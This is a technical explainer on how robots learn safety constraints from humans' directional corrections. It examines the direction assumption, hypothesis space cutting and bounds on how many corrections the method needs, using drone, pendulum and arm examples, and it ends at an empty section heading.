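# Do human directional corrections point a learning machine toward safer states?

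## How people correct a learning machine while it moves

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics in which a person watches a machine and steps in when it does something wrong. The machine uses each intervention as evidence of what the person wants and adjusts its later behaviour. Older methods teach the robot in separate sessions before it starts work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect people to supervise robots instead as robots become more common. Their example is a warehouse that keeps receiving stock the robot has never handled.

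A directional correction, such as "left", "up" or "slower", tells a machine which way to change its motion but not by how much. Methods that learn from these corrections rely on the direction assumption, which is that a correction tends to move the system toward what the person giving it considers safer or better. A few keyboard taps can teach a machine a safety rule if this assumption holds, but they can teach it a wrong rule if it doesn't.

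People correct a learning machine while it moves because safety rules are hard to write down. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that carries food through a crowded restaurant. To avoid spills, it needs limits on its speed and on how the weight sits on the tray, and these are complex to model. The right distance from diners also varies, since some feel secure with the robot a foot or two away and others want more room.

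### A drone, a gate and a keyboard

Xie and colleagues tested their method partly with a computer game. A simulated drone starts near the ground and has to reach a yellow ball on the far side of a narrow rectangular gate. The player can see the gate, but the drone's controller has only a rough estimate of how far ahead the gate is and no information about its size or its position in the other directions. The game picks one of three targets at random, all higher than the gate, so the direct route hits the top of the frame.

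The person watches the drone through two cameras, one that follows it and one that stays fixed. A red curve shows the drone's planned path. The left and right arrow keys direct the drone left and right, the up and down arrows direct it forward and backward, and Shift and Ctrl direct it higher and lower. Enter resets the game and serves as the emergency stop. After each correction, the simulation pauses for about 0.15 seconds while the controller revises its safety rule.

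In control engineering, the drone's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position, tilt and speed. Its action is what the controller commands at that moment, here the thrust of each of the four rotors. A policy is a rule that turns any state into an action. A plan is the sequence of actions the controller has computed for its next few steps, together with the states they would lead to. The red curve shows the plan.

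The controller chooses among plans with the help of two functions. The first is the task cost J, a number that it tries to make small:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, u_t) + h(x_T)$$

Here x is the state, u the action and T the number of steps in the plan. The term c adds up penalties along the way, such as for effort, and h measures how far from the target the plan ends. The second function, the safety constraint g, accounts for the gate, which J leaves out. It is negative when a plan is safe and positive when it is not. The safety margin, −g, is how far the plan is from becoming unsafe. The formula for g contains adjustable weights, which the controller has to learn from the person. The starting weights make the drone overcautious, so it hangs back from the gate until the person has made a few corrections.

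Model predictive control (MPC) combines the two functions by looking for the plan with the lowest J among those that keep g at or below zero. The controller carries out only the first action of that plan, checks the new state and plans again. In a second game by Xie and colleagues, with a robot arm, each plan covers two seconds in 20 steps of a tenth of a second. Because the controller replans after every action, a change to g takes effect almost at once, while the machine is still moving.

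J and g each depend on every thrust in the plan. The gradient of either function is the direction of change in those thrusts that makes it rise fastest, and the opposite direction makes it fall fastest. Just below the top bar of the gate, J falls if the drone climbs toward the target, while g falls if the drone drops away from the bar. A person who presses Ctrl at that point is putting distance from the bar ahead of progress toward the target.

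### What each kind of feedback asks of the person

Tapping a key is one of several ways people can tell a machine what they want. The table shows what each would look like with the drone.

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Flies the drone through the gate by hand | A complete example flight |
| Preference | Watches two flights and picks the better one | An order between the two |
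| Stop signal | Halts the drone in mid-flight | A moment when going on seemed worse than stopping |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls for a stretch, then lets go | The exact actions for that stretch |
| Magnitude correction | Pushes the drone, gently or hard | A direction and an amount |
| Directional correction | Taps Ctrl | A direction |

Robotics researchers often separate evaluative feedback, where a person judges how well the machine is doing, from corrective feedback, where the person shows it how to do better, as the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) does. Corrective feedback can be absolute, where the person supplies the right action, or relative, where the person supplies a change to the machine's own action.

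Demonstrations take a lot of effort to give. They usually cover a whole episode, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, whereas a correction covers a few steps. Someone demonstrating with a many-jointed robot arm has to control every joint correctly at every moment, and a drone pilot has to keep the aircraft stable while steering it. Demonstrations are also limited for learning about safety, because good ones stay inside the safe region and so contain few examples of what lies outside it.

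Preferences are easier to give. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, compare the task to web search, where few people could name the best pages for a query but most can tell which of two results is more useful. Early in learning, however, both flights may crash into the gate, leaving the person no good reason to prefer either.

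A stop signal takes one key press and conveys little information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every type of feedback as a choice from a set of options, so it interprets pressing the off switch as a preference for the robot stopping where it is over finishing its plan. That preference doesn't indicate what the robot should have done instead.

Takeovers fill that gap but require skill and time from the person. In HG-DAgger, a method that *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes, the person decides when to intervene and steers the robot from unsafe states back to safe ones, and the learner then copies those actions. *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025) compared takeovers with temporary corrections that add to the robot's own motion and then fade. The fading corrections typically kept the expert busy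 about 30% less of the time. They had a size as well as a direction, so this figure applies to relative corrections in general and doesn't show how much time direction-only corrections would save.

### Why direction alone appeals

To see what a learner does with the size of a correction, take the example in Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee too high above a table, and a person sitting nearby pushes the arm down. The learner first bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. This gives a guess at the path that the person had in mind. It then adds up certain features along both paths, such as the distance to the table or the tilt of the mug, and shifts the weight of each feature in proportion to the difference:

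$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} + \alpha\,(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r))$$

Here θ is the weights, Φ is the feature totals, ξ_h is the person's presumed path, ξ_r is the robot's path, and α is the learning rate. Doubling the force of a push doubles how far the path bends, so the strength of the push directly affects what the robot learns, whether or not the person meant it to.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, saw a problem with relying on the size of a correction near the end of learning, when the robot is almost doing what the person wants. If the drone's plan crosses the gate 1 metre too high, any downward shift of less than 2 metres brings it closer to the right height. Once the error has shrunk to 10 centimetres, the shift has to stay under 20 centimetres. A downward push of 50 centimetres, which would have helped before, now leaves the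 drone 40 centimetres too low, even though the direction is still right.

The same thing happens in more dimensions. If the person's dissatisfaction grows evenly with distance from the desired motion, the helpful pushes in a plane fill a disc around that motion, with the current motion on its rim. Halving the distance shrinks the disc to a quarter of its area. The range of valid directions doesn't shrink, because any direction within 90 degrees of the one that reduces dissatisfaction fastest counts. That is half of all directions, however close the robot is to the desired motion.

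Counting half of all directions as valid is generous, but someone choosing at random would also be right half the time, so a learner that treats every correction as valid needs people to do much better than chance. Even a valid direction is sure to bring an improvement only if the step is small enough. A correction that gives a direction and no amount cannot itself overshoot, but the step the learner takes in response can, so the designer has to choose the step size instead of the person giving the correction.

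*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which directional corrections took people less mental effort than demonstrations and gave competitive results. Jin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both ask for corrections to actions, partly for practical reasons. A drone has to tilt before it can move left, so in the game the left arrow stands for more thrust on one rotor and less on the opposite one.

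### From better trajectories to safer ones

The idea that a person need only improve on what the machine is doing goes back at least to Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. Their robot proposed a motion for a grocery checkout task, and the user answered with a slightly better one. The longer 2016 paper added household chores and let users respond by tapping a better motion in a ranked list, moving the arm by hand in a mode that makes it feel weightless, or dragging a point of the path on a screen. Users did not have to know the best motion, because their feedback only had to improve on the robot's proposal on average.

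Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers applied the approach to physical pushes in conference papers from 2017 and 2018, which the 2021 article on the coffee-carrying robot brings together. Until then, most controllers had treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and returned to its old path when the person let go. With the new approach, the arm updated its estimate of the person's objective in response to a push and replanned the rest of the task.

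A separate line of work uses corrections that give a direction but no amount. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) in 2015, according to *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019). COACH changes the policy directly instead of learning a cost function. The person gives −1, 0 or +1 for each dimension of the action, and the learner multiplies this by a step size that the designer fixed beforehand. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) also describes a second model in COACH that predicts the person's advice in each state. The policy changes more in states where the advice has been consistent, because the prediction is stronger there, than in states where the advice has gone back and forth.

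Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) extended COACH to neural networks in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* and used it to teach a simulated racing car from screen images. One word could stand for several changes at once, so "left" meant both turning the wheel and easing off the accelerator. Li and colleagues criticise COACH for turning each direction into an exact target action. Old targets go out of date as the policy improves, and a learner that keeps training on them can get worse.

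Jin and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2020. Like the robot with the coffee, their learner infers a cost function, but like COACH it uses only the direction of each correction. It uses each correction to rule out the cost functions that contradict it, rather than to take a fixed step. Xie and colleagues applied this scheme to safety constraints in 2024, with a journal version in 2026. Their method appears to be the first to learn safety constraints from directional corrections. Their claim that it is the first to learn them from human feedback is slightly too broad, since one of their baselines adapts a 2023 method by Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek for learning constraints from stop signals.

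Throughout this history, learning methods have assumed that the person's input is an improvement. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) treats all three inputs in its title as intentional improvements to the robot's behaviour. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, go further and define a correction as a change that makes the behaviour better. For their experiments, they generate artificial corrections and keep only those that score higher than the original behaviour, so no correction can be wrong unless they add noise later. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, however, wrote that human teachers "occasionally advise wrong corrections" and gave their simulated teacher an adjustable error rate.

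Xie and colleagues also change what corrections are assumed to point toward, from better states to safer ones. People correct machines for many reasons, and someone who presses the up arrow because the drone is slow may not be making it any safer. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the premise as an "empirical observation". It states that the directions people give, "when available", usually move the robot somewhere safer. The paper's description of the method lists the same idea among its "intuitions", with an example about a driver close to an obstacle but no count of real corrections, so it is unclear what was observed.

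## What the assumption says in exact terms

Xie and colleagues start from three intuitions about how people correct a robot. Corrections improve safety on average. People make them while the robot is still inside the region they consider safe, since steering a car after it has crashed achieves nothing. People also prioritize safety over the task more strongly as danger gets closer. The formula built on these intuitions differs from the plain phrase "toward safer states" because it accepts some corrections that reduce safety and rejects some that increase it.

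### From the intuitions to a formula

The controller in the drone game combines the task cost J and the safety constraint g into a single number, B, and looks for the plan that makes B smallest:

$$B = J - \gamma \ln(-g)$$

The quantity inside the logarithm, −g, is the safety margin. As the margin shrinks toward zero, B rises without limit, which keeps the plan away from the boundary. The designer picks γ (gamma), a positive number that sets how heavily this penalty weighs against the task. A larger γ keeps the plan farther from the boundary. Xie and colleagues used 0.1 for a simulated pendulum and 50 for the drone.

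A correction a is a list of numbers with one entry for every action value in the plan. Only the entries for the first action can differ from zero, because the controller replans before it reaches the later ones. A tap on Ctrl puts −1 in the entries for the drone's four rotors and 0 everywhere else. The direction assumption then becomes

$$\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla B \rangle \ge 0$$

Here −∇B is the change to the planned actions that makes B fall fastest. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. The symbol ā is the average of the corrections a person might give to the same plan.

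The g inside this B is the person's own constraint, which the robot doesn't have access to. If g were the constraint the robot currently uses, the robot's plan would already minimise B, so the gradient would be zero and every correction would score zero. A correction is therefore informative only because the two constraints differ.

Xie and colleagues also allow the person's idea of safety to vary a little. They represent it as a small region of constraints instead of a single constraint, and the inequality has to hold for every constraint in some part of that region. A diner who wants slightly more room on one day than on another still fits the assumption. But if the diner's idea of a safe distance changes a lot during one lesson, there may be no single region that fits all the corrections.

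Splitting B into its two parts gives a more useful form:

$$\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla J \rangle + \frac{\gamma}{\text{margin}}\,\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla g \rangle \ge 0$$

The first inner product, the task gain, is how fast the correction lowers the task cost. The one after the fraction, the safety change, is how fast the correction widens the safety margin. Both describe the whole plan, since changing the first thrust alters every state that follows.

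Xie and colleagues leave γ out of this expansion, although their comment below it still describes γ as the weight between the two improvements. Their appendix includes γ. Using the version without γ for the drone game would give safety a fiftieth of its proper weight.

Dividing the safety change by the margin expresses it as a fraction of the remaining margin. The formula combines this fraction with task cost, and γ sets their relative weight. The units of g don't matter, because doubling g everywhere would double both the safety change and the margin.

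This division expresses the intuition about growing caution, but it comes from the logarithm in B, which is there to keep the controller's plans safe whether or not anyone corrects them. A different penalty would make caution grow at a different rate. Xie and colleagues point out that the formula is consistent with their intuition, but this follows from their choice of B and is not evidence about people.

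The intuition about timing separately requires g to be negative for the current plan under the person's own constraint. Otherwise the logarithm is undefined, so the formula does not cover corrections that come too late.

### A valid correction can make the plan less safe

Suppose γ is 1 and the drone is flying toward the gate. The player taps Shift, which sends the drone up toward the target but closer to the top bar. Say the task gain is +1 and the safety change is −1. At a margin of 2, the sum is 1 − 1/2 = +0.5, so the tap is a valid correction even though it makes the plan less safe. At a margin of 0.5, the sum is 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, so the same tap is a wrong correction.

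A tap on Ctrl, the opposite key, has a task gain of −1 and a safety change of +1. At a margin of 2, it counts as wrong even though it makes the plan safer.

| Safety margin | Shift: task gain +1, safety change −1 | Ctrl: task gain −1, safety change +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5, valid | −0.5, wrong |
| 1 | 0, valid | 0, valid |
| 0.5 | −1, wrong | +1, valid |

At a margin of exactly 1 both keys pass, because the inequality accepts a sum of zero.

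A cautious player who steers away from the gate early, while there is still plenty of room, is moving toward safer states, but those taps can still count as mistakes under the formula. The formula is less strict than the phrase "toward safer states" for corrections that help the task, and stricter for corrections that hinder it.

A correction that helps the task but hurts safety is valid as long as the margin is at least γ times the safety loss divided by the task gain. For the Shift tap in the table, that threshold is 1. It would be 0.1 with the pendulum's γ and 50 with the drone's. So the same tap, made for the same reason, can be valid or wrong depending on γ, which the person making it has never seen.

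Xie and colleagues varied γ from 0.01 to 10 in the pendulum simulation and found that the learner needed about the same number of corrections throughout. A program that knew the true constraint calculated each correction from the gradient of B, so every correction was valid by construction. The test shows that the learner works with different values of γ when its teacher makes the same trade-off. Because no person took part, it doesn't show whether any value of γ describes the trade-off that people make.

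Testing whether a correction points toward safety requires looking at the safety change by itself. Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, separate effects in this way to help engineers understand why a controller misbehaves. Given a correction such as "slower", they compute an inner product for each term of the cost function. A term is consistent with the correction if minimising that term alone would move the plan in the correction's direction. One correction can agree with some terms and conflict with others. They run a similar check on any constraint whose limit the plan has reached, to see whether it blocks the change the expert wants.

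Taken literally, "toward safer states" means ⟨a, −∇g⟩ > 0, whatever happens to the task. Researchers who know the true constraint can check real corrections against both versions, and some key presses will satisfy only one of them.

Barron and Zhang also warn that a fault may appear far from its cause. A slowdown one second into a plan can come from a cost on sideways movement five seconds ahead. Because the person sees only the slowdown but the gradient depends on the whole plan, a correction that looks right for the next moment can still score badly overall.

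### Half of all directions are valid

Jin and colleagues had used a simpler condition for learning cost functions:

$$\langle a, -\nabla J \rangle > 0$$

In their version, J contains the weights the learner has to find, and it covers everything the person cares about, including obstacles. There is no separate safety term, and so no margin. The inequality is strict, so a correction at exactly a right angle to the best direction does not satisfy it. Their robot plans a whole motion and keeps to it until the next update, so a correction can apply to any step of the plan, not only the first.

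They contrast this with the condition behind magnitude corrections. If u stands for the planned actions, a magnitude correction has to satisfy

$$J(u + a) < J(u)$$

On a contour map of J, the corrections that pass the directional test fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat surface through the current plan. The magnitude corrections that pass fill only the inside of the contour through that plan, a region that shrinks as the plan improves.

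The maximum length of a helpful push also depends on its angle. If the contours are circular and the plan is 10 centimetres from the desired one, the limit is 20 centimetres for a push straight at the target, 10 for a push 60 degrees off, and about 3.5 for a push 80 degrees off. All three directions are equally valid as directional corrections, so a person can give only valid corrections and still help very little with some of them.

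In a pendulum simulation, Jin and colleagues gave a magnitude-based learner corrections of three fixed sizes, always in a valid direction. With the largest corrections, the robot's errors rose sharply again after about 30 corrections, when it had nearly learned the task. This did not happen with corrections a fifth smaller, and with the smallest corrections learning was stable but slow. These results are consistent with a shrinking region, but the timing of the corrections also varied randomly between the three sizes, so size may not explain the whole difference.

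Jin and colleagues call the directional condition less restrictive than the magnitude condition. This holds when J is shaped like a bowl, because any push that lowers the cost then also points into the half-space. It can fail when J has several valleys. Suppose a robot plans to pass a post on the left, but the person wants it to pass on the right. A big enough push to the right lands on a better path, so it is valid as a magnitude correction. But the first few centimetres of that push bring the robot closer to the post and raise the cost, so it is wrong as a directional correction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, with several valleys, their condition can also fail if the person aims for different valleys in successive corrections.

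Reversing a correction reverses the sign of its score, so a push in a random direction is valid half the time. The same is true of a random key press in the drone game, because the keys come in opposite pairs and exactly one key in each pair is valid at any moment, except in the rare case where both score zero.

Evidence for the direction assumption has to beat that 50%, and a majority of valid corrections in a small sample is not enough on its own. Someone guessing at random gets 14 or more right out of 20 about 6% of the time, so at least 15 of 20 corrections must be valid to rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard.

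*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) reports a test of this kind for web search. It studies systems that propose something and get back a slightly better version from the user. Its premise is that users' clicks reveal a better ranking of search results than the one they were shown. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 undergraduates who each had ten questions to answer with Google, and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Five assessors had independently judged how relevant each result was. By their judgments, the new ranking was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and no different in the rest. Excluding ties, the feedback pointed the right way about six times in seven, far more often than chance would explain.

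The same procedure can be applied to steering a drone toward a gate, but the figure doesn't carry over, because clicking on a link is a much easier judgement. The procedure needs a measure of what is better that doesn't depend on the feedback, a count of how often the feedback agrees with that measure, and a comparison of that count with chance.

### Every correction, the average correction, or only some

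"Tends to" allows at least three readings of the direction assumption. The strictest is that every correction is valid. A weaker one is that the average correction is valid, with individual mistakes cancelling out. A third is that corrections are valid in some states and not in others.

Shivaswamy and Joachims had already set out the first two for their own kind of feedback. In the strict version, each piece of feedback closes at least a fraction α of the gap between what the system proposed and the best possible proposal. If α is 0.1, for instance, each piece of feedback must close at least a tenth of the gap. In the weaker version, which Jain and colleagues applied to robots, the feedback has to do this only in expectation. Both papers also allow for slack, an amount by which the feedback may fall short. With enough slack, the inequality fits feedback of any quality, so it is no longer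 an assumption by itself. It still shows how much bad feedback can hurt the learner. The upper limit on the learner's average shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as feedback accumulates, while the other equals the average slack divided by α and remains if people keep making mistakes at the same rate.

Jin and colleagues first state their condition for every correction, then relax it to apply only to the average correction, because real corrections are noisy. To get an average, they suggest either having the person give several corrections while the robot carries out one plan, or having the robot repeat the plan and collect corrections each time.

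An average correction can be wrong even when most of the corrections in it are valid. If a player responds to the same plan with three valid taps that score +0.2 each and one invalid tap that scores −1, the average score is −0.1. One very good correction can also outweigh several poor ones. Doubling the size of a correction can change the sign of the average score, although it cannot change the sign of that correction's own score. In the drone game, Shift alters the thrust of all four rotors and the left arrow alters only two, so Shift would count for more in the average.

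Xie and colleagues state their assumption for the average correction and write that averaging can soften the effect of human mistakes. Their algorithm, however, updates the safety rule after each correction. The drone then has a new plan, and the next correction applies to that plan, so it can't be averaged with the first. In practice, the method relies on the strictest reading of the assumption, which is that it holds for every correction.

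That reading is hard to satisfy over a whole lesson. If each correction has a 95% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that 16 in a row are valid is about 44%. At 99%, it is about 85%. So a person whose corrections are far better than chance can still break the strict assumption in a typical lesson.

Under the reading that limits validity to certain states, a good overall rate can hide a bad rate in those states. If a player's taps are valid 95% of the time in open air and 30% of the time close to the gate, and four taps in five come in open air, then 82% of all the taps are valid. Yet near the gate, the player does worse than someone pressing keys at random. A useful measurement would therefore report how often corrections are valid at different safety margins.

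Shivaswamy and Joachims ran such a check. About a third of their students unknowingly received search results in reverse order, and another third had the top two results swapped. Clicks gave accurate feedback in all the groups, so in that setting the accuracy of the feedback did not depend much on how good the original proposal was.

The qualifier "when available" in the abstract by Xie and colleagues limits the assumption to moments when someone chose to step in. A supervisor who overlooks nine dangerous plans out of ten and corrects the tenth in a valid direction still satisfies it. The assumption also doesn't justify a learner in treating the absence of a correction as approval.

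People use their own judgement to choose when to intervene. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, notes that this decision doesn't always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang found that the robot's behaviour just before an intervention helps to forecast corrections, so their timing is not random. Wang also points out that the field's usual assumption that a correction is an improvement only ranks the corrected behaviour above what the robot was about to do. It doesn't require the correction to be the best one available or to have anything to do with safety.

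Because people choose when to correct, the share of valid corrections depends on how the researcher collects them. Someone who taps a key only when sure may be right nearly every time, but would probably make more mistakes if told to steer continuously or respond to every plan, because they would also have to act when in doubt. Measurements of continuous steering are therefore only indirect evidence about the direction assumption, and they may understate how reliable people are when they can choose when to correct.

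## How a learner turns one correction into a safety rule

Xie and colleagues call their method hypothesis space cutting. The learner starts with a large set of candidate safety constraints, its hypothesis space. It assumes each correction is right under the person's own constraint, so it discards any candidate under which the correction would be a mistake. It then controls the robot with a candidate from the middle of those that remain, until the next correction.

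A candidate is a list of weights. In the drone game, there are 20 of them:

$$g_\theta = -1 + \theta_1\phi_1 + \dots + \theta_{20}\phi_{20}$$

Each feature φ measures how close the planned path comes to one spot at the gate's distance. Ten features cover positions from side to side, and ten cover heights. A positive weight marks a spot as dangerous, and a negative weight marks it as safe. The −1 stays fixed to set the scale, since multiplying g by a positive number would not change how the drone flies.

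Each weight can lie anywhere between −80 and 100, so the hypothesis space starts as a 20-dimensional box. At its centre every weight is 10, which marks every spot as somewhat dangerous, so the drone stays back from the gate at first.

The learner then repeats four steps:

1. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the hypothesis space, and take its centre as the current guess.
2. Control the robot with that guess until the person gives a correction.
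3. Work out two inequalities that the person's own constraint has to satisfy if the correction was valid.
4. Discard every candidate that fails either inequality, and go back to step 1.

The loop ends when the person is satisfied or the number of corrections reaches a preset limit. Pressing the emergency stop doesn't remove any candidates.

Jin and colleagues had used almost the same loop to learn cost functions. Their version needs only one inequality per correction, and the robot restarts its motion after each update, whereas in the later method it continues from where it is.

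### Two inequalities from one key press

The direction inequality is the direction assumption with a candidate's weights in place of the person's unknown ones:

$$\text{task gain} + \gamma\,\frac{\text{safety change}_\theta}{\text{margin}_\theta} \ge 0$$

The learner has the task cost J, so it can calculate the task gain of any key press. For any candidate safety rule, it can also calculate the current plan's safety margin and how the key press would change it. The learner keeps the candidate if the key press would be a valid correction given these numbers.

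Multiplying through by the margin gives a simpler form:

$$\text{task gain} \times \text{margin}_\theta + \gamma \times \text{safety change}_\theta \ge 0$$

The margin and the safety change are both weighted sums of known quantities, so this inequality is linear in the weights. Its boundary is a straight line with two weights, a plane with three, and the equivalent of a plane in 20 dimensions with 20.

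The safety inequality comes from the intuition about timing, which implies that the plan was still safe when the human corrected it. The learner therefore discards every candidate for which g is zero or greater on that plan. This inequality is also linear, and it guarantees the positive margin that the multiplication above requires.

A single key press shifts the learner's rule in the direction of the correction, and it also makes the learner treat the plan the person objected to as safe, if only barely. Some of the candidate rules it eliminates would have made the robot more cautious.

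Because both boundaries are flat, the hypothesis space remains a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the largest ellipsoid inside it is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. In the pendulum simulation, each update took less than 30 milliseconds.

### Why every cut passes through the current guess

Every correction scores exactly zero under the robot's current constraint. Zero is the border between valid and wrong, so that constraint, which is the robot's current guess, always lies on the boundary of the direction inequality.

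The cut always passes through the learner's guess, and the correction determines its angle and which side the learner keeps. In the drone game, the six steering keys form three opposite pairs, so any given plan has three possible cuts, and the two keys in each pair keep opposite sides.

The same fact gives a plainer reading of the inequality. Under the current guess, the task gain and the safety term add up to zero. Subtracting that sum from the candidate's sum leaves

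$$\frac{\text{safety change}_\theta}{\text{margin}_\theta} \ge \frac{\text{safety change}_{guess}}{\text{margin}_{guess}}$$

The learner keeps a candidate constraint if, relative to the margin, the correction improves safety at least as much under that candidate as under the current guess. For example, when someone taps Ctrl to lower the drone, the learner keeps the constraints that make descending look safer than it does under the current guess.

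J and γ have both dropped out, so they influence which plan the person sees but have no effect on the cut once that plan is fixed. This helps explain why the learner needed about the same number of corrections at every value of γ that Xie and colleagues tried. Because the learner takes J as given, it attributes every correction to safety, so a tap made out of impatience changes g in the same way as a tap made to avoid a crash.

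The position of the guess matters because the cut has to go through it. Any cut through the middle of the hypothesis space removes a substantial part of it, but a cut through a corner might remove very little.

The most obvious middle is the centre of gravity. Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, give a theorem that a cut through this point leaves at most about 63% of the volume, in any number of dimensions. But finding the centre of gravity takes too much computation when there are many weights, so both robot methods use the centre of the largest ellipsoid instead.

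### One cut worked through

The pendulum simulation has only two weights, so its hypothesis space fits on a sheet of paper. A motor has to swing the pendulum from hanging down to standing upright. A hidden rule limits a combination of its angle and speed:

$$0.6 \times \text{angle} + 1 \times \text{speed} < 3$$

The learner is given the form of this rule and the 3 on the right, but not the weights 0.6 and 1. It checks the rule one time step ahead. Its hypothesis space is the square in which both weights lie between −6 and 2, and its first guess is the centre, (−2, −2). With both weights negative, a fast upward swing counts as safe, so the pendulum's initial behaviour is too risky, unlike the drone's, which was too cautious.

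Suppose the plan puts the pendulum at an angle of 1.5 radians and a speed of 2 radians per second at the next step. The total is 2.9 under the true rule, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Under the first guess, the total is −7 and the margin is 10. The human now gives a correction toward less torque.

For the safety inequality, the learner puts the planned angle and speed into the rule:

$$1.5\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2 < 3$$

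For the direction inequality, it compares proportional safety changes. Less torque lowers the speed at the next step but doesn't yet affect the angle, so the safety change is proportional to the speed weight, θ₂. Dividing by the margin gives −2/10 under the guess, and every surviving candidate has to match or exceed that:

$$\frac{\theta_2}{3 - 1.5\,\theta_1 - 2\,\theta_2} \ge -0.2 \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \theta_1 - 2\,\theta_2 \le 2$$

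Substituting the guess gives −2 + 4 = 2, so the guess lies exactly on the line. The true weights give 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so they remain possible.

The square has an area of 64. The direction inequality removes half of it, because its boundary is a line through the centre. The safety inequality removes a further 2.7 from the top right corner. About 46% of the square is left, and the next guess is the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the remaining region.

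### How many corrections the method needs

Xie and colleagues give an upper limit, K, on the number of corrections:

$$K = \frac{\ln\left(\tau_r\,\rho^r / \text{Vol}\right)}{\ln(1 - 1/r)}$$

Here r is the number of weights, Vol is the volume of the starting box, ρ is the radius of a ball of constraints that would all satisfy the person, and τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. The result is rounded up.

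The argument behind the formula compares the volume of the hypothesis space with the volume of the ball. If every correction is valid for every constraint in the ball, no cut removes any of the ball. Each cut is supposed to leave at most 1 − 1/r of the previous volume, so after K cuts the hypothesis space would be smaller than the ball it has to contain, which is impossible. The guess must therefore have entered the ball before then, leaving the person nothing to correct.

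The argument needs a ball rather than a single true point, because a hypothesis space with almost no volume can still be long, like a needle, and contain candidates that are far apart. Jin and colleagues assume a single true set of weights, and their limit guarantees only that the volume becomes small. In practice, nobody knows how large the ball is for a particular person, so the designer has to choose its size, ρ. A smaller ρ gives a higher limit.

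For the pendulum, r is 2, Vol is 64 and ρ is 0.02. The formula gives 15.6, or 16 corrections after rounding. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, which is the value you get if you leave π out of the disc's area.

A larger problem is that the shrink factor 1 − 1/r is wrong when there is only one weight. The hypothesis space is then an interval and the guess is its midpoint, so a single correction leaves half the interval. But the factor is zero when r = 1, which would mean the correction leaves nothing.

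The factor of 1/2 also fails with two weights. It could hold only if every cut through the centre split the shape exactly in half, because otherwise one piece is larger than half. This is true of a square but not of a triangle. If a triangle is cut parallel to one side, through the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside it, the larger piece has 5/9 of the area.

Boyd also states the factor 1 − 1/n for this method, without proof. Xie and colleagues cite a 1988 paper on the method of inscribed ellipsoids for this factor. According to Khachiyan (1990), in *An Inequality for the Volume of Inscribed Ellipsoids*, that paper proved a bound on the volume of the largest ellipsoid inside the shape, not on the volume of the shape itself. Each cut through the centre shrinks the ellipsoid to at most 0.888 of its previous volume, in any number of dimensions. Khachiyan improved the figure to 0.844.

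That result can replace the doubtful step. If the ball of acceptable constraints remains after every cut, the largest ellipsoid is never smaller than the ball. For a cube-shaped starting box with half-width R, this gives a limit of r ln(R/ρ) / 0.17.

The table shows the two limits and the number of corrections needed if each correction exactly halved the hypothesis space. The arm, from a second simulation, has two links and five weights. Each weight starts between −3 and 3, and ρ is 0.2. For the drone, ρ = 1 is only an illustration, because Xie and colleagues don't report the value they used.

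| System | Weights | Limit with 1 − 1/r | Limit with 0.844 | If every cut halves the space | Simulated corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 16 | 63 | 16 | about 12 on average |
| Two-link arm | 5 | 69 | 80 | 23 | 25 to 30 |
| Drone | 20 | about 2,100 | about 530 | 156 | none reported |

The published formula gives a limit on corrections that is too low when there are few weights and about four times higher than necessary when there are 20. In both cases, the learner comes close in a finite number of valid corrections, and the simulated learners needed far fewer than the guaranteed limit of 63 or 80.

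The drone's figures are harder to reconcile with a short lesson. Even if every correction halved the hypothesis space, the learner would need about 156 corrections to pin down all 20 weights to within 1. Lessons in the user study ended after at most 25 corrections, which would shrink the space to about 42% of its original width in an average direction. A typical weight could still vary over a range of about 76.

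A drone that flies well after 15 corrections has therefore found one of many sets of weights that produce acceptable flights to the targets it has been given, without learning the person's constraint in any detail. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern with cost functions, where the robot's motion became right well before the weights did. This makes short lessons possible, but it also makes the limit K a poor guide to how long lessons take.

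### What the simulations tested

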